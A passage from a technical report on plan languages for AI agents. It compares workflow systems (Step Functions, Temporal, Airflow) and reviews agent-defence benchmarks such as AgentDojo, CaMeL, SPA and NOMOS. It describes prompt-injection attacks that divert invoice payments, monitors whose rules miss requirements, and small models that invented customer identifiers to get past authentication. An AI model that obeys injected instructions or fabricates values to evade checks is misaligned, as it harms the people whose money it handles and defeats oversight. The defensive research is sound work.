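Simplicity's exact analysis will be hard to reproduce for agent plans. O'Connor designed Simplicity programs to use no information from outside the transaction, so a user can test one beforehand and know that the network will get the same result. An invoice plan has to act on replies that haven't arrived yet, so a user can't test it beforehand with the same certainty.

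The danger of reentrancy does carry over to agent plans. Suppose one agent's plan calls `pay`, and the bank's confirmation email reaches a second agent before the first has recorded the payment. The second agent may see the invoice as unpaid and pay it again. Contract programmers usually prevent reentrancy by updating their records before calling another contract. An agent can do the same by marking the invoice "payment in progress" before calling `pay`, as long as every other plan skips invoices with that mark.

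## Why workflow systems moved from declarative languages to ordinary code

Workflow orchestration means running a long business process across many services and bringing it to a proper end even if some of them fail. For example, a process that charges a card, waits three days for stock and then books a courier must survive any server restarts during the wait. Engineers have been choosing languages for such processes for more than twenty years. Many started with declarative formats, which describe the steps as structured data, and later switched to ordinary code.

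### From XML to Python

The Business Process Execution Language (BPEL) describes a process in XML. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.0 in April 2007, after nearly four years of work, according to the software news site InfoQ (2007). OASIS (2007) credited BPEL with bringing business processes closer to the business department. BPEL was less restricted than it looked, because it had variables and `while` loops. Its XML was also long-winded, and copying a value took several nested elements.

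Airbnb published Airflow in 2015. Users write a Python program that builds a graph of tasks, and Airflow runs the tasks in the order the graph requires. According to Airflow's documentation, workflows written as code are easier to maintain, test and share. The graph cannot contain a cycle, so the plans themselves have a restricted format, even though users write them in a Turing-complete language.

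A year later, Amazon's cloud business took the opposite approach when it launched Step Functions (AWS, 2016), a service that triggers, tracks and retries the steps of a process and shows them as a diagram. Users define each process as a state machine in Amazon States Language, a JSON format.

Uber released Cadence in 2017. A Cadence workflow is an ordinary program, and the engine handles crashes. Two of Cadence's creators founded Temporal in 2019 to develop a successor. Pulumi, launched in 2018, likewise let engineers describe servers and networks in ordinary code, using the loops, functions, editors and test tools they already used.

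AWS (2025) then added its own code-first system, durable functions, which save their progress and can pause for up to a year. AWS said that developers were spending significant time on code to track progress and handle failures, and that durable functions let them use familiar programming languages. AJ Stuyvenberg, an engineer whom InfoQ (2025) quotes, found them very similar to Step Functions, but "entirely expressed as code instead of yaml step definitions".

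### The invoice retry in both forms

In Amazon States Language, the payment step with five attempts looks like this:

```json
"Pay": {
  "Type": "Task",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:123456789012:function:Pay",
  "Retry": [{
    "ErrorEquals": ["BankUnavailable"],
    "IntervalSeconds": 60,
    "MaxAttempts": 4,
    "BackoffRate": 1
  }],
  "Catch": [{
    "ErrorEquals": ["BankUnavailable"],
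    "Next": "ReportFailure"
  }],
  "Next": "RecordPayment"
}
```

`Resource` identifies the tool. `MaxAttempts` counts only the retries, so 4 allows five attempts. `BackoffRate` multiplies the wait after each failure, so a rate of 1 keeps the wait at one minute. If the designer omits the retry fields, the defaults are three retries, a first wait of one second and a rate of 2, according to AWS's documentation and its *interface RetryProps*. The workflow would then stop retrying the bank after about seven seconds.

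Here is the same logic as a durable function, in simplified Python:

```python
def settle(context, invoice):
    for attempt in range(5):
        if context.step(pay, invoice) == "paid":
            context.step(record_payment, invoice)
            return "paid"
        context.wait(60)
    return "bank unavailable"
```

(The code also waits a minute after the last failure, which the JSON version doesn't.) If the company wants to switch to a second bank after the third failure, the developer adds an `if` to the loop, while the JSON version needs extra states and transitions. But a checker can read the retry limit from a field of the JSON, and it may not be able to work out the limit from code, because the developer can write any loop.

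### How Amazon States Language grew

At first, Amazon States Language could pass data between steps and compare values, but it could not calculate. A developer explains in InfoQ (2022) that any processing needed a separate program in AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on request. One example in Amazon's specification of the language calls a Lambda program just to add 3 and 4.

AWS added four built-in functions in 2020. AWS (2022) announced 14 more and said customers had asked for them. The new functions could add numbers but not multiply them. A workflow that needed 12 × 85 could add 85 twelve times in a loop, or call Lambda. According to Japanese slides on Speaker Deck, one developer built integer multiplication entirely from the built-in functions.

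AWS (2024) then added variables and an embedded language called JSONata to Step Functions. In *Simplifying developer experience with variables and JSONata in AWS Step Functions*, Ramadoss and Mahapatro rewrote a workflow that checks an insurer's new customers. JSONata expressions replaced the Lambda programs that had checked each customer's email address, social security number and postal address. This moved some computation back from tools into the workflow definition, where a reviewer can read it.

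However, JSONata's *Programming constructs* describes JSONata as Turing-complete, and this expression never finishes:

```
( $count := function($n) { $count($n + 1) }; $count(1) )
```

According to AWS's *Transforming data with JSONata in Step Functions*, a JSONata expression fails if it runs for more than one second, uses too much memory or nests its calls too deeply. AWS therefore gave up guaranteed termination for calculations and relied on run-time limits instead, as Monty's developers did.

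AWS kept some restrictions that matter more for security. It left out JSONata's `$eval` function. It also doesn't let expressions compute a step's `Resource`, so a checker can still list every service operation that a workflow may call. Expressions can compute a call's arguments, though, so the checker may detect that a workflow writes to a database but not which table it writes to.

Eight years after launch, Step Functions' format for connecting steps included a general-purpose language, JSONata. AWS's *Intrinsic functions for JSONPath states in Step Functions* says the older built-in functions will get no further capabilities and recommends JSONata instead.

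### Recording and replaying a workflow

Code-first systems such as Temporal and AWS durable functions use durable execution to survive crashes. The engine saves the result of every step in a log. After a crash, it runs the code again from the beginning, but returns the saved result for any step already in the log instead of repeating it.

Suppose the bank is unavailable at first and accepts the payment a minute later, and the server crashes before `record_payment`:

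| Step | First run | Replay after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| First `pay` | Calls the bank, saves "unavailable" | Returns "unavailable" from the log |
| `wait` | Waits a minute | Continues at once |
| Second `pay` | Calls the bank, saves "paid" | Returns "paid" from the log |
| `record_payment` | Server crashes | Updates the accounts |

This kind of engine identifies each step by its place in the run, so unlike AshPL's interpreter, it treats the two `pay` calls as separate even though they have the same arguments.

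AWS re:Post gives the example of a workflow that fails after 25 of its 30 steps and doesn't repeat those 25 when it resumes. But if the server crashes after the bank has paid and before the engine saves the result, the replay calls the bank again, so the payment still needs a unique reference.

Replay works only if the code takes the same path each time. This code breaks the rule:

```python
if hour_now() < 17:
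    context.step(pay, invoice)
else:
    context.step(queue_for_tomorrow, invoice)
```

Suppose a workflow's code pays an invoice before 17:00 and queues it after that. The code runs at 16:59 and pays the invoice. If the server then crashes and the workflow engine, Temporal, replays the code at 17:01, the code issues a request to queue an invoice that the company has already paid. Temporal compares each request with the log and reports an error when they differ. The developer can prevent this error by reading the clock in a recorded step.

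Code between the steps must therefore be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and saved results always lead to the same actions. It cannot read the clock, draw random numbers or contact the network directly. Starlark has much the same rule. Workflow systems that people chose for their freedom are thus restricted again, but in a different way, since deterministic code can still loop forever. Temporal stops a run when its log exceeds 51,200 entries, a limit that works like fuel.

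Editing the code can also break a replay. If a developer adds a step while a run is paused, the new code no longer matches the old log. Because a run can pause for up to a year, a company may need to keep several versions of a workflow running.

An interpreter that saves a plan's whole state, as Monty's can, avoids these problems because it has nothing to replay.

Recording also makes ordinary agents more durable. An integration that AWS (2026) announced in September records every model call and tool call of a Pydantic AI agent as a step. A model may return a different reply to the same prompt the second time, so replay must use the saved reply to follow the original path. Reusing the reply also avoids paying for another model call.

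### Which checks were lost

Amazon States Language never guaranteed that a workflow would end, since a step's `Next` field can point back to an earlier step. A validator that AWS released with Step Functions reported missing `Next` fields and state machines with no final state. The invoice state machine that could alternate forever between Paying and Waiting would pass both tests, because it has final states.

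The main thing workflow systems lost by moving to ordinary code was an explicit graph of steps. A checker can search a JSON definition for a path to `Pay` that avoids the manager's approval. With ordinary code, it first has to work out which steps the code can reach, and no general method can do this exactly. It is just as hard to establish that the code is deterministic. Checkers can flag obvious calls to the clock but may miss calls hidden in a library, so developers also test new code by replaying old logs.

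Airflow workflows are easier to check than durable functions because the Python program first produces a graph, which a checker can examine before any task starts. AWS has a similar library for writing code that generates a Step Functions definition. Such a graph has to allow for every possible result in advance, whereas a durable function's next step can be determined once the previous result arrives.

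### Declarative tools that kept their place

AWS is still adding features to Step Functions. Its *Recent feature launches* lists 28 new service connections in March 2026 and a step for agent reasoning in June. AWS also lets an agent use an existing Step Functions workflow as a tool, so a model can start a process that people have designed and tested.

Terraform and Kubernetes, which manage computer infrastructure, remain mostly declarative too. In 2020, HashiCorp released a kit that let developers write Terraform configurations in languages such as Python and TypeScript. The company ended support in December 2025, saying the kit had not found a large enough market. Pulumi, which had mainly promoted the use of real programming languages, added support for YAML in 2022.

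Infrastructure suits a declarative format better than an invoice workflow does. An engineer describes the servers that should exist, and Terraform compares this with what does exist and works out the changes, so the engineer doesn't have to specify the order of work. Terraform can also preview the changes, which depends on having the description as data. An invoice workflow consists mostly of order, waiting and responses to failure, so the engineer has to specify these.

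Agent developers also use declarative formats. In October 2025, OpenAI released a visual builder for connecting an agent's steps on a canvas, and Microsoft's Agent Framework accepts workflows written in YAML. A person usually designs the workflow once and a model then operates within it, so the popularity of these formats isn't evidence that models write them well.

### Microsoft's retired planners

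Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a library for building agents, included a planner that had a model write a complete plan in a restricted, custom XML format. According to Microsoft's *Migrating from the Sequential and Stepwise planners* (2023), a user could inspect the plan before running it and save it for later, and writing the whole plan at once took fewer tokens than choosing one step at a time. But the models often wrote invalid XML, and after a few steps they began to invent functions.

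According to Microsoft's *The future of Planners in Semantic Kernel* (2024), the developers then had models write plans in C#, Python and JavaScript, and all three worked "remarkably better". But they saw no safe way to run such code in a company, so they looked for a deliberately limited language and chose Handlebars, a template language that can only call functions supplied by the developer. It has conditions and loops over collections, so it resembles the step lists described earlier.

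Handlebars was also unfamiliar to models because their training data contained less of it, so Microsoft had to keep adding instructions to the prompt until the planner used as many tokens as the XML version. In July 2024, Microsoft announced that a Python planner would replace the Handlebars planner that autumn, because Azure, its cloud service, could now run Python in locked-down containers.

By May 2025, Microsoft had announced in *Semantic Kernel* (2025) that it was ending the Handlebars planner in favour of "more reliable mechanisms such as function calling". In function calling, the model requests one or more tool calls, receives the results and chooses the next step, so the user no longer gets a complete plan to approve. Microsoft's current documentation, *Planning*, describes function calling as more powerful and easier to use for most purposes.

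Microsoft published no success rates for any of these planners, and the models are now two or three years old. The case is also hard to interpret because the first replacement tried to make the notation more familiar, while the last one stopped producing complete plans. The complaints about training data apply to XML and Handlebars, but not to a restricted language that looks like Python, which Microsoft doesn't report having tried.

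### Developers' reasons and models' reasons

Many of the developers' reasons for preferring code matter less for plans that models write. A company may run a workflow for years, so it cares about version control and how easily engineers can change the workflow, but nobody has to maintain a plan that pays one batch of invoices. Long JSON definitions irritate people, while a model that writes them uses more tokens and has more chances to make a mistake.

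Developers can also give up static checks because they review each other's code and test it against a simulated bank before it handles real money. A plan that a model has just written has usually had no review or testing.

Two of the lessons do apply to models. If Microsoft's experience is typical, familiar notation helps models as it helps people. Plan languages will also face the same pressure to grow that Amazon States Language did, because an agent that handles invoices, for example, will need to multiply prices and compare dates. Designers can provide these operations as built-in functions that always finish, without embedding a Turing-complete language.

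A company could also combine the two kinds of system by running the interpreter for a restricted language as a durable program. A checker could then examine the plan as data, and the engine underneath would handle crashes. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a project that attempted this by running Amazon States Language on Cadence. The project's developers marked it as unfinished, and it lacked retries, among other features.

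## What the restrictions cost in agent performance

The benchmark score of an agent with a restricted plan language combines four kinds of performance loss, each with a different remedy. Such an agent might, for example, fail to pay an invoice.

The language may be unable to express a computation the task needs. SPA's plans cannot add, so a plan that needs the sum of three delivery charges has to get it from the isolated model, which may get it wrong. The designer could fix this by including arithmetic in the language.

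The planner may commit to a plan too early. If a supplier emails to say that the invoice is now on a web portal, an agent that reads the email can go there, but a plan written beforehand has no step for it. The planner could write more branches in advance, or the system could let it revise the plan.

The planner may choose the right steps but write them incorrectly because its training data contained little of the language. Examples, error messages or a more familiar notation could help.

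The checker may also reject a correct plan. An invoice comes from outside the company, so a rule that keeps untrusted data away from `pay` blocks the supplier's account number even when it is genuine. A looser rule would allow the payment, but it might also allow a payment to an attacker's account.

To isolate one of these costs, an experiment has to change one thing and keep everything else the same.

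### AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 office-type tasks: 40 with email, calendars and files, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. The agent works with simulated tools, and a program checks its answer and the resulting state of the simulated environment. Utility is the share of tasks that pass this check. In other runs, the benchmark hides an attacker's instructions in tool results and counts how often the agent follows them.

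The tasks differ in how much a planner can settle in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what the request leaves open. A request to change an address leaves nothing open if it includes the new address. A request to pay the bill in a named file leaves the amount and the payee open, but a plan can read both into variables. A request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves the actions themselves open, so no planner can specify them before reading the list.

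AgentDojo doesn't test branching much. When Girrens and Wang classified its tasks, they found only nine in which a condition determines whether a later action happens. Its results may therefore understate how much committing to a plan early hurts agent performance.

### CaMeL with and without its checks

In CaMeL, a model writes a complete plan in a restricted Python before it sees any tool results. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy based on where the values came from. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The seven-point difference combines the effects of the restricted language, the advance planning, the separate extraction model and the policy checks.

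Other teams have measured larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, though the adaptation may have caused some of the failures. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the agent read each result before choosing its next call, completed 59. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, and CaMeL reduced utility the most on four of the models. Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls but can update its policy during the run, reduced utility by at most seven points.

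Some of CaMeL's failures come from missing documentation. A plan that calls `get_order(17)` must specify in advance which field holds the amount, such as `amount` or `total`, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result first. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the format of results, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed this information to perform reasonably. CaMeL's developers had also added it in their own tests. Committing to a plan early causes this problem, but documenting each tool once can remove it.

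Documentation doesn't help with the to-do list, where untrusted data specifies the actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) says that such systems struggle with tasks of this kind and calls this a fundamental limitation.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, measured the cost of CaMeL's checks separately. They ran CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with and without its policies, and did the same with their own system, ELBA. In ELBA, the model writes programs in Haskell, and a program can pass a tool's result to a new model call that writes more code. ELBA therefore doesn't have to commit itself before it sees results. Without attacks, the systems completed this many of the 21 tasks:

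| Model | CaMeL, no checks | CaMeL, with checks | ELBA, no checks | ELBA, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Total of 84 | 61 | 20 | 64 | 37 |

CaMeL lost 41 of its 61 successes when the checks were added. The language and the early commitment were the same in both columns, so apart from chance variation between runs, the checks caused the whole loss.

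Comparing CaMeL with ELBA gives a rougher estimate of how much early commitment reduces task completion. Without checks, ELBA completed only three more tasks than CaMeL, and the difference could be due to chance for every model. The gap was wider when the tool results contained planted instructions, with ELBA completing 81% of the runs and CaMeL 69%. The three Claude models account for the whole gap, since GPT-5.4 did slightly better with CaMeL. The two systems also use different languages, so early commitment may not explain all of the difference. ELBA took about three times as long to run because it called the model more often.

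Zhou and colleagues didn't test an unrestricted agent on these tasks, so their results don't show how many of the 84 runs it would have completed.

### SPA's missing baseline

SPA's utility on AgentDojo was 53.0% without information-flow checks and 29.0% with them. These averages give more weight to task groups with more attack runs. With each task counted once, SPA completed 51 of the 97 tasks without the checks and 27 with them. Of the 24 tasks lost, ten were in the email and calendar group, seven in travel, six in Slack and one in banking.

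Girrens and Wang used the same model, GPT-5.4-nano, and the same language in both tests, so the checks again caused this loss. With the checks on, about 53% of trials ended in a rejected plan, usually because the plan passed one tool's output to another tool that accepts only trusted data. Many ordinary tasks require this, such as paying the amount on a bill.

SPA failed 46 tasks even without the checks. The experiment can't show why, because every configuration used plans written in SPA's language, which left no unrestricted baseline. Some tasks may have needed a computation that the language lacks or information that the planner couldn't see. An ordinary agent would probably have failed others too, because GPT-5.4-nano is a small model. A baseline from another study would be a fair comparison only if it used the same model.

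Without flow checks, about 81% of trials reached execution. The other 19% probably produced syntactically malformed plans, because the only remaining test before execution is whether the plan is well formed. SPA doesn't let the planner correct malformed plans.

A second experiment measures part of the utility lost by committing to a plan early. Girrens and Wang split each AgentDojo task into two to five successive requests, with a new plan for each. SPA normally shows the planner only descriptions of earlier results. Letting the planner read the results themselves raised utility from 62.5% to 65.9%, with flow checks off in both configurations.

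The average gain was small, but results in individual domains changed a lot in both directions. Banking rose from 9 to 13 of 16 tasks, while travel fell from 14 to 10 of 20. The planner still couldn't see results from the current request. The researchers had also done some of its work by dividing the tasks into requests that each specified the next step.

Hiding the tools reduced performance far more than hiding the results. SPA has an optional mode in which the planner never sees the installed tools and plans with tools that a model invents from the user's request. A separate step is then meant to match these to real ones. In the single-request test, utility fell from 53.0% to 14.1%, mainly because the matching step failed in about three quarters of trials.

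### Single-shot plans for computer use

Agents that operate a computer's screen usually take a screenshot, click or type something, and look again. A single-shot plan has to anticipate what the screen might show at every step. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for this by having its plans ask a vision model about the screen. In simplified form, part of a plan might read:

```python
screen = describe_screen()
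if verify(screen, "a cookie banner covers the page"):
    click(find("button that rejects cookies"))
```

The planner writes the plan before it sees any screen. The vision model can supply a position or a yes-or-no answer, but it cannot add steps.

These plans are much longer than those for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
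| Branches | 4 | 40 |

About half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't run on any given occasion.

The researchers tested the plans on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They left out CaMeL's security policies, so the results don't include any effect of policy checks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the plans completed 31 of 109 tasks (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts.

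The 109 tasks appear to be those that Claude had solved as an ordinary agent. It scored 37.7% on the benchmark's 369 tasks, which is 139 tasks, and subtracting the 30 that OSWorld counts as solved automatically leaves 109. If these are the same tasks, single-shot planning lost about 72% of Claude's successes at the first attempt.

That figure is somewhat unfair to single-shot plans, because ordinary Claude might also fail some of the 109 tasks on a second run, and single-shot plans might solve tasks outside that set. But counting five attempts is too generous, because ordinary Claude had only one. Extra attempts also help in practice only if something can identify the successful one and undo the others, for example by reversing duplicate payments of an invoice.

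The number of attempts also matters for the paper's claim that single-shot planning improves small models by up to 19%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 24.4% on its own and 29.0% with single-shot plans and three attempts. With plans and only one attempt, it scored 22.0% including the 30 automatic successes, slightly less than on its own. In addition, a separate model wrote the plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning in advance.

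How much single-shot planning reduces performance depends heavily on the planner's instructions. In a test with UI-TARS, the agent completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts when the planner had a general prompt, and 35 when it had a prompt with instructions to check the screen before acting and a tool for doing so. The second prompt also included routines for common problems such as cookie banners, so the planner did not have to work out how to handle them for each task.

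One comparison suggests that the main problem is planning without seeing the tools' results, rather than writing the whole plan at once. Fides, another defence, calls the planner again at every step but hides the tools' results from it. On the same 60 tasks, Fides completed 20 at the first attempt and the single-shot plans completed 25. With five attempts, the totals were 40 and 39. Repeated planning therefore brought little benefit while the results stayed hidden. Fides also used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while the single-shot plans used 1.88 times as many.

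Foerster and colleagues expect single-shot planning to improve as models reason better. They compared nine planners on 17 tasks, and GPT-5 did best with 12 successes. All nine models date from 2025, so current planners may do better.

Other defences also look worse on less predictable tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on its own, more open-ended benchmark. Most completed over half of the AgentDojo tasks under attack, but on the new benchmark the defended systems based on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. The comparison doesn't separate defences that plan in advance from those that don't.

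### Evidence that expressive code helps

CodeAct (2024) provided early evidence that agents do better when they can write ordinary code. Wang and colleagues compared models that called tools in Python with models that called them in JSON or structured text. Python raised the success rate by up to about 20 percentage points. Python is more expressive, but the models were probably also more familiar with it than with the researchers' JSON format, which may explain part of the gain. The agents could read each result before writing more code, so the gain was not affected by having to commit to a plan early.

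Companies that sell agent software have since reported similar benefits. Anthropic said in November 2025 that letting Claude call tools from code reduced average token use by 37% on complex research tasks and raised accuracy on an internal knowledge-retrieval test from 25.6% to 28.5%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and Pydantic's weather example, described earlier, was also a vendor's test.

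In a 2026 academic comparison, Zhou and colleagues also showed that a restriction can prevent mistakes. They asked two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 5, to compile bibliographies for 100 computer science topics. One wrote Haskell programs in ELBA, and the other called a web search tool and wrote the citations itself. The second agent made about four times as many model calls and read about 65 times as many input tokens.

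The comparison agent got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925. ELBA's type rules accept only records that come directly from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, so the model couldn't invent these details. But the agents used different sources, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from writing code.

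Restricting the control flow can also raise accuracy. λ-RLM did so for small models, but its advantage shrank with models that were better at writing code. Whether a restriction helps or hurts therefore depends partly on which mistakes the model would otherwise make.

### Small languages and familiar ones

Joshi (2026) argues in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* that small, specialised languages make models more reliable. Unlike Java, he says, a small language offers few ways to write the same thing, so a model can learn to write it correctly from a handful of examples. These languages also usually have a checker whose error messages refer to the task. For instance, his language for testing distributed systems makes it impossible to specify a client's action before choosing the client.

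Joshi presents this as an observation and gives no measurements. His examples include SQL and the diagram language Mermaid, which are both common in models' training data. He acknowledges this and does not settle how well smaller models would handle a truly new language.

SPA comes close to testing that case. It used a small model as the planner, a new language, and a prompt with a full specification and three worked examples. If the estimate above is right, about one plan in five was still malformed, so the examples were not enough to make this model reliable, at least without a chance to correct its errors.

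ELBA's results were much better. Its four models had to write Haskell using a task-specific library, and ELBA returned any type errors to them for correction. They averaged 0.13 retries per run, which took up 3.4% of the running time, and ran out of retries in only 7 of 2,688 runs. However, these models were much stronger than GPT-5.4-nano, and Haskell is an established language that would have been in their training data.

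Two results described earlier suggest how much unfamiliar notation can reduce performance. Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer than half as many Brainfuck problems when it couldn't generate the code with Python, though it also lost access to its command shell. GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell sharply when a grammar forced it to write XML.

These findings are compatible with Joshi's argument if a language's small size and its familiarity are separate advantages. A restricted Python could have both. Testing this would require two languages with the same constructs and the same checks, one written like Python and one in a new notation.

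### The results side by side

In this table, the change runs from the less restricted system to the more restricted one.

| Study | Restriction | Models | Change in success | Cost it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers | Restricted Python, single-shot planning and checks | Models from 2025 or earlier | 84% to 77% | All four together |
| Zhou and colleagues | CaMeL's policy checks | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 | 61 to 20 of 84 | Checks |
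| Zhou and colleagues | CaMeL instead of ELBA, both without checks | Same four | 64 to 61 of 84; under attack, 81% to 69% | Early commitment, mixed with differences in language |
| Girrens and Wang | SPA's flow checks | GPT-5.4-nano | 51 to 27 of 97 | Checks |
| Girrens and Wang | Hiding results of earlier requests | GPT-5.4-nano | 65.9% to 62.5% | Part of early commitment |
| Foerster and colleagues | Single-shot plans for computer use, without checks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a separate planner | 109 to 31 tasks in one attempt, or 62 in five | Mostly early commitment |
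| CodeAct | JSON or text instead of Python | Models from 2024 or earlier | Up to about 20 points lower | Expressiveness and syntax |
| Study of obscure languages | No generator for Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 to 27 of 80 | Syntax, mixed with loss of the shell |

Of the four effects on performance, the effect of checks is the best measured. Checks lowered performance substantially in CaMeL, ELBA and SPA, the three systems that researchers ran with and without them. None of these studies isolates the effect of banning unbounded loops and recursion, the restrictions that guarantee a plan will end. CodeAct comes closest to measuring the effect of expressiveness, but it also changed the notation.

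The performance losses from different restrictions may also interact, so a designer can't add them up. With checks on, CaMeL completed 41 fewer tasks and ELBA only 27 fewer. Perhaps ELBA lost fewer because it could react to results, but the two systems also enforced different policies.

A clearer experiment would test one model on the same tasks in a series of systems, changing one thing at a time. The first system could be an ordinary agent that writes Python and reads every result. Later systems could require the whole program in advance, then forbid `while` and recursion, then replace Python's notation with JSON, and finally add the policy checks. Comparing results before and after the ban on `while` and recursion would show how much guaranteed termination lowers performance.

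## Why a plan that ends and can be analysed may still be unsafe

This plan pays one invoice:

```python
invoice = read_invoice("latest")
pay(invoice.account, invoice.total)
mark_paid(invoice.number)
```

Suppose a plan pays the latest invoice using three tool calls. It has no loops, so it ends if the tools reply. A checker can list the calls and confirm that the plan makes exactly one payment. But if the invoice is a forgery, the plan pays the fraudster.

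### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish between safety and liveness properties of programs, following Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and Lamport's example is that a program terminates.

The exact definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of program states, in which a run that stops repeats its last state forever. A property *P* is a set of runs. If σ is a run, σ*ᵢ* its first *i* states, α any finite beginning and β any continuation, then:

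- *P* is a safety property if, for every σ outside *P*, there is an *i* such that σ*ᵢ*β is outside *P* for every β.
- *P* is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in *P*.

"Never pay a fraudster" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after such a payment can undo the violation. "The plan ends" is a liveness property, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Restricted languages can guarantee some safety properties, such as a limit of 481 calls, which the 482nd call permanently breaks, or a ban on tools outside a given list. These properties restrict how many calls a plan makes and which tools it uses, but not who receives the money.

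The forged invoice shows that a plan can end and still do harm. A monitoring service shows the reverse:

```python
while True:
    for invoice in list_unpaid_invoices():
        if invoice.overdue:
            alert_accounts_team(invoice.number)
    wait(3600)
```

This program can only read invoices and alert one team, so it can never pay a fraudster. It runs indefinitely, and if it stopped, overdue invoices would go unnoticed.

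Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "pay the supplier and nobody else" combines the safety property "never pay anyone else" with the liveness property "eventually pay the supplier". A plan with no steps ends and satisfies the safety property, but it never pays the supplier.

### A harmful call that the tool accepts

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in τ²-Bench carry out any well-formed request, even one the written policy forbids, and report no error. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable booking with a single call to a tool it is allowed to use. The theft from the ALEX exchange also relied on actions that the exchange's contracts accepted.

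Without safeguards, the agent tested in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) on the airline tasks broke the policy in 234 of 353 calls that changed a record, or 66.3%. A more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation lowers the rate to 36.8%.

The remedy is to check each call's arguments against the current records, in addition to checking the tool's name. NOMOS turns a written policy into such checks. With these checks in place, 3 of 116 such calls broke the policy, and task success did not fall. For the invoice plan, a similar check would compare the account with the company's supplier register before the plan calls `pay`.

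### A missing or faulty rule

A checker can test a plan only against the rules it has. If it had no rule about flights already flown, it would have approved the faulty cancellation plan that He and colleagues describe.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for tool calls and used the proof language Lean to prove that its decisions follow its rules. They wrote 45 rules to cover the parts of τ²-Bench's policies that such a monitor can enforce. The monitor let through no call that these rules forbid, but a language model that judged the results against the full policy reported violations in 6.5% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without the monitor. The researchers audited 88 of these reports and found mistakes by the judge, false records of customer consent, and requirements that the 45 rules didn't cover. The proofs could not detect the missing requirements.

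Translating a policy into rules also introduces errors. A human audit in *PolicyGuard* (2026) compared a generated checklist with the 43 requirements of an airline policy. The checklist stated 34 exactly, covered eight partially and omitted one. It also listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers.

In NOMOS, a model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for structural faults like this one. People soon complain about a rule that is too strict, but they may not notice one that is too weak. In one test, a rule weaker than the policy allowed an attacker's change to a calendar.

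A survey of 38 studies, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), warns that a checker with a wrong formula can approve an unsafe plan. Proofs about the rules themselves can find some of these errors. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, reports 38 machine-checked cases of faulty specifications. Some specifications contradicted each other, some were impossible to satisfy, and others were false for the benchmark's own reference program. One error had survived manual review. But a consistent set of rules can still omit a rule needed for safety.

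A company can look for missing rules by giving the checker plans it knows are harmful and seeing whether any pass. It can also have the checker reject every action that no rule expressly permits, as LeanGuard does. A missing rule then delays a legitimate payment, whereas it could let a fraudulent one through if the checker allowed every action that no rule forbids.

### Untrusted values

The text of the invoice plan contains no account number, so nobody can tell from reading it whether the account is genuine. SPA's trust labels are meant to stop an attacker's account number from reaching `pay`.

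On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. Yu and colleagues, whose company developed NOMOS, compared it with Progent, which generates its rules from each request:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

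Nine of the 16 attacks that got past Progent exploited the request "pay the bill, like last month". The request doesn't include an account number, so a rule based on it couldn't specify the right account. NOMOS stopped these attacks, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. With only 16 ordinary tasks, the difference between NOMOS and no defence could be due to chance.

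In 8 of 288 attacks on NOMOS, the agent diverted the payment to a familiar payee, which the policy permits. Matching each payment to an outstanding purchase order could catch these diversions.

The model itself can also supply bad values. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), two small open models invented customer identifiers to get past an authentication step. A check could require the identifier to come from the authentication tool's reply. The study's safeguards stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely.

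### A tool that doesn't match its description

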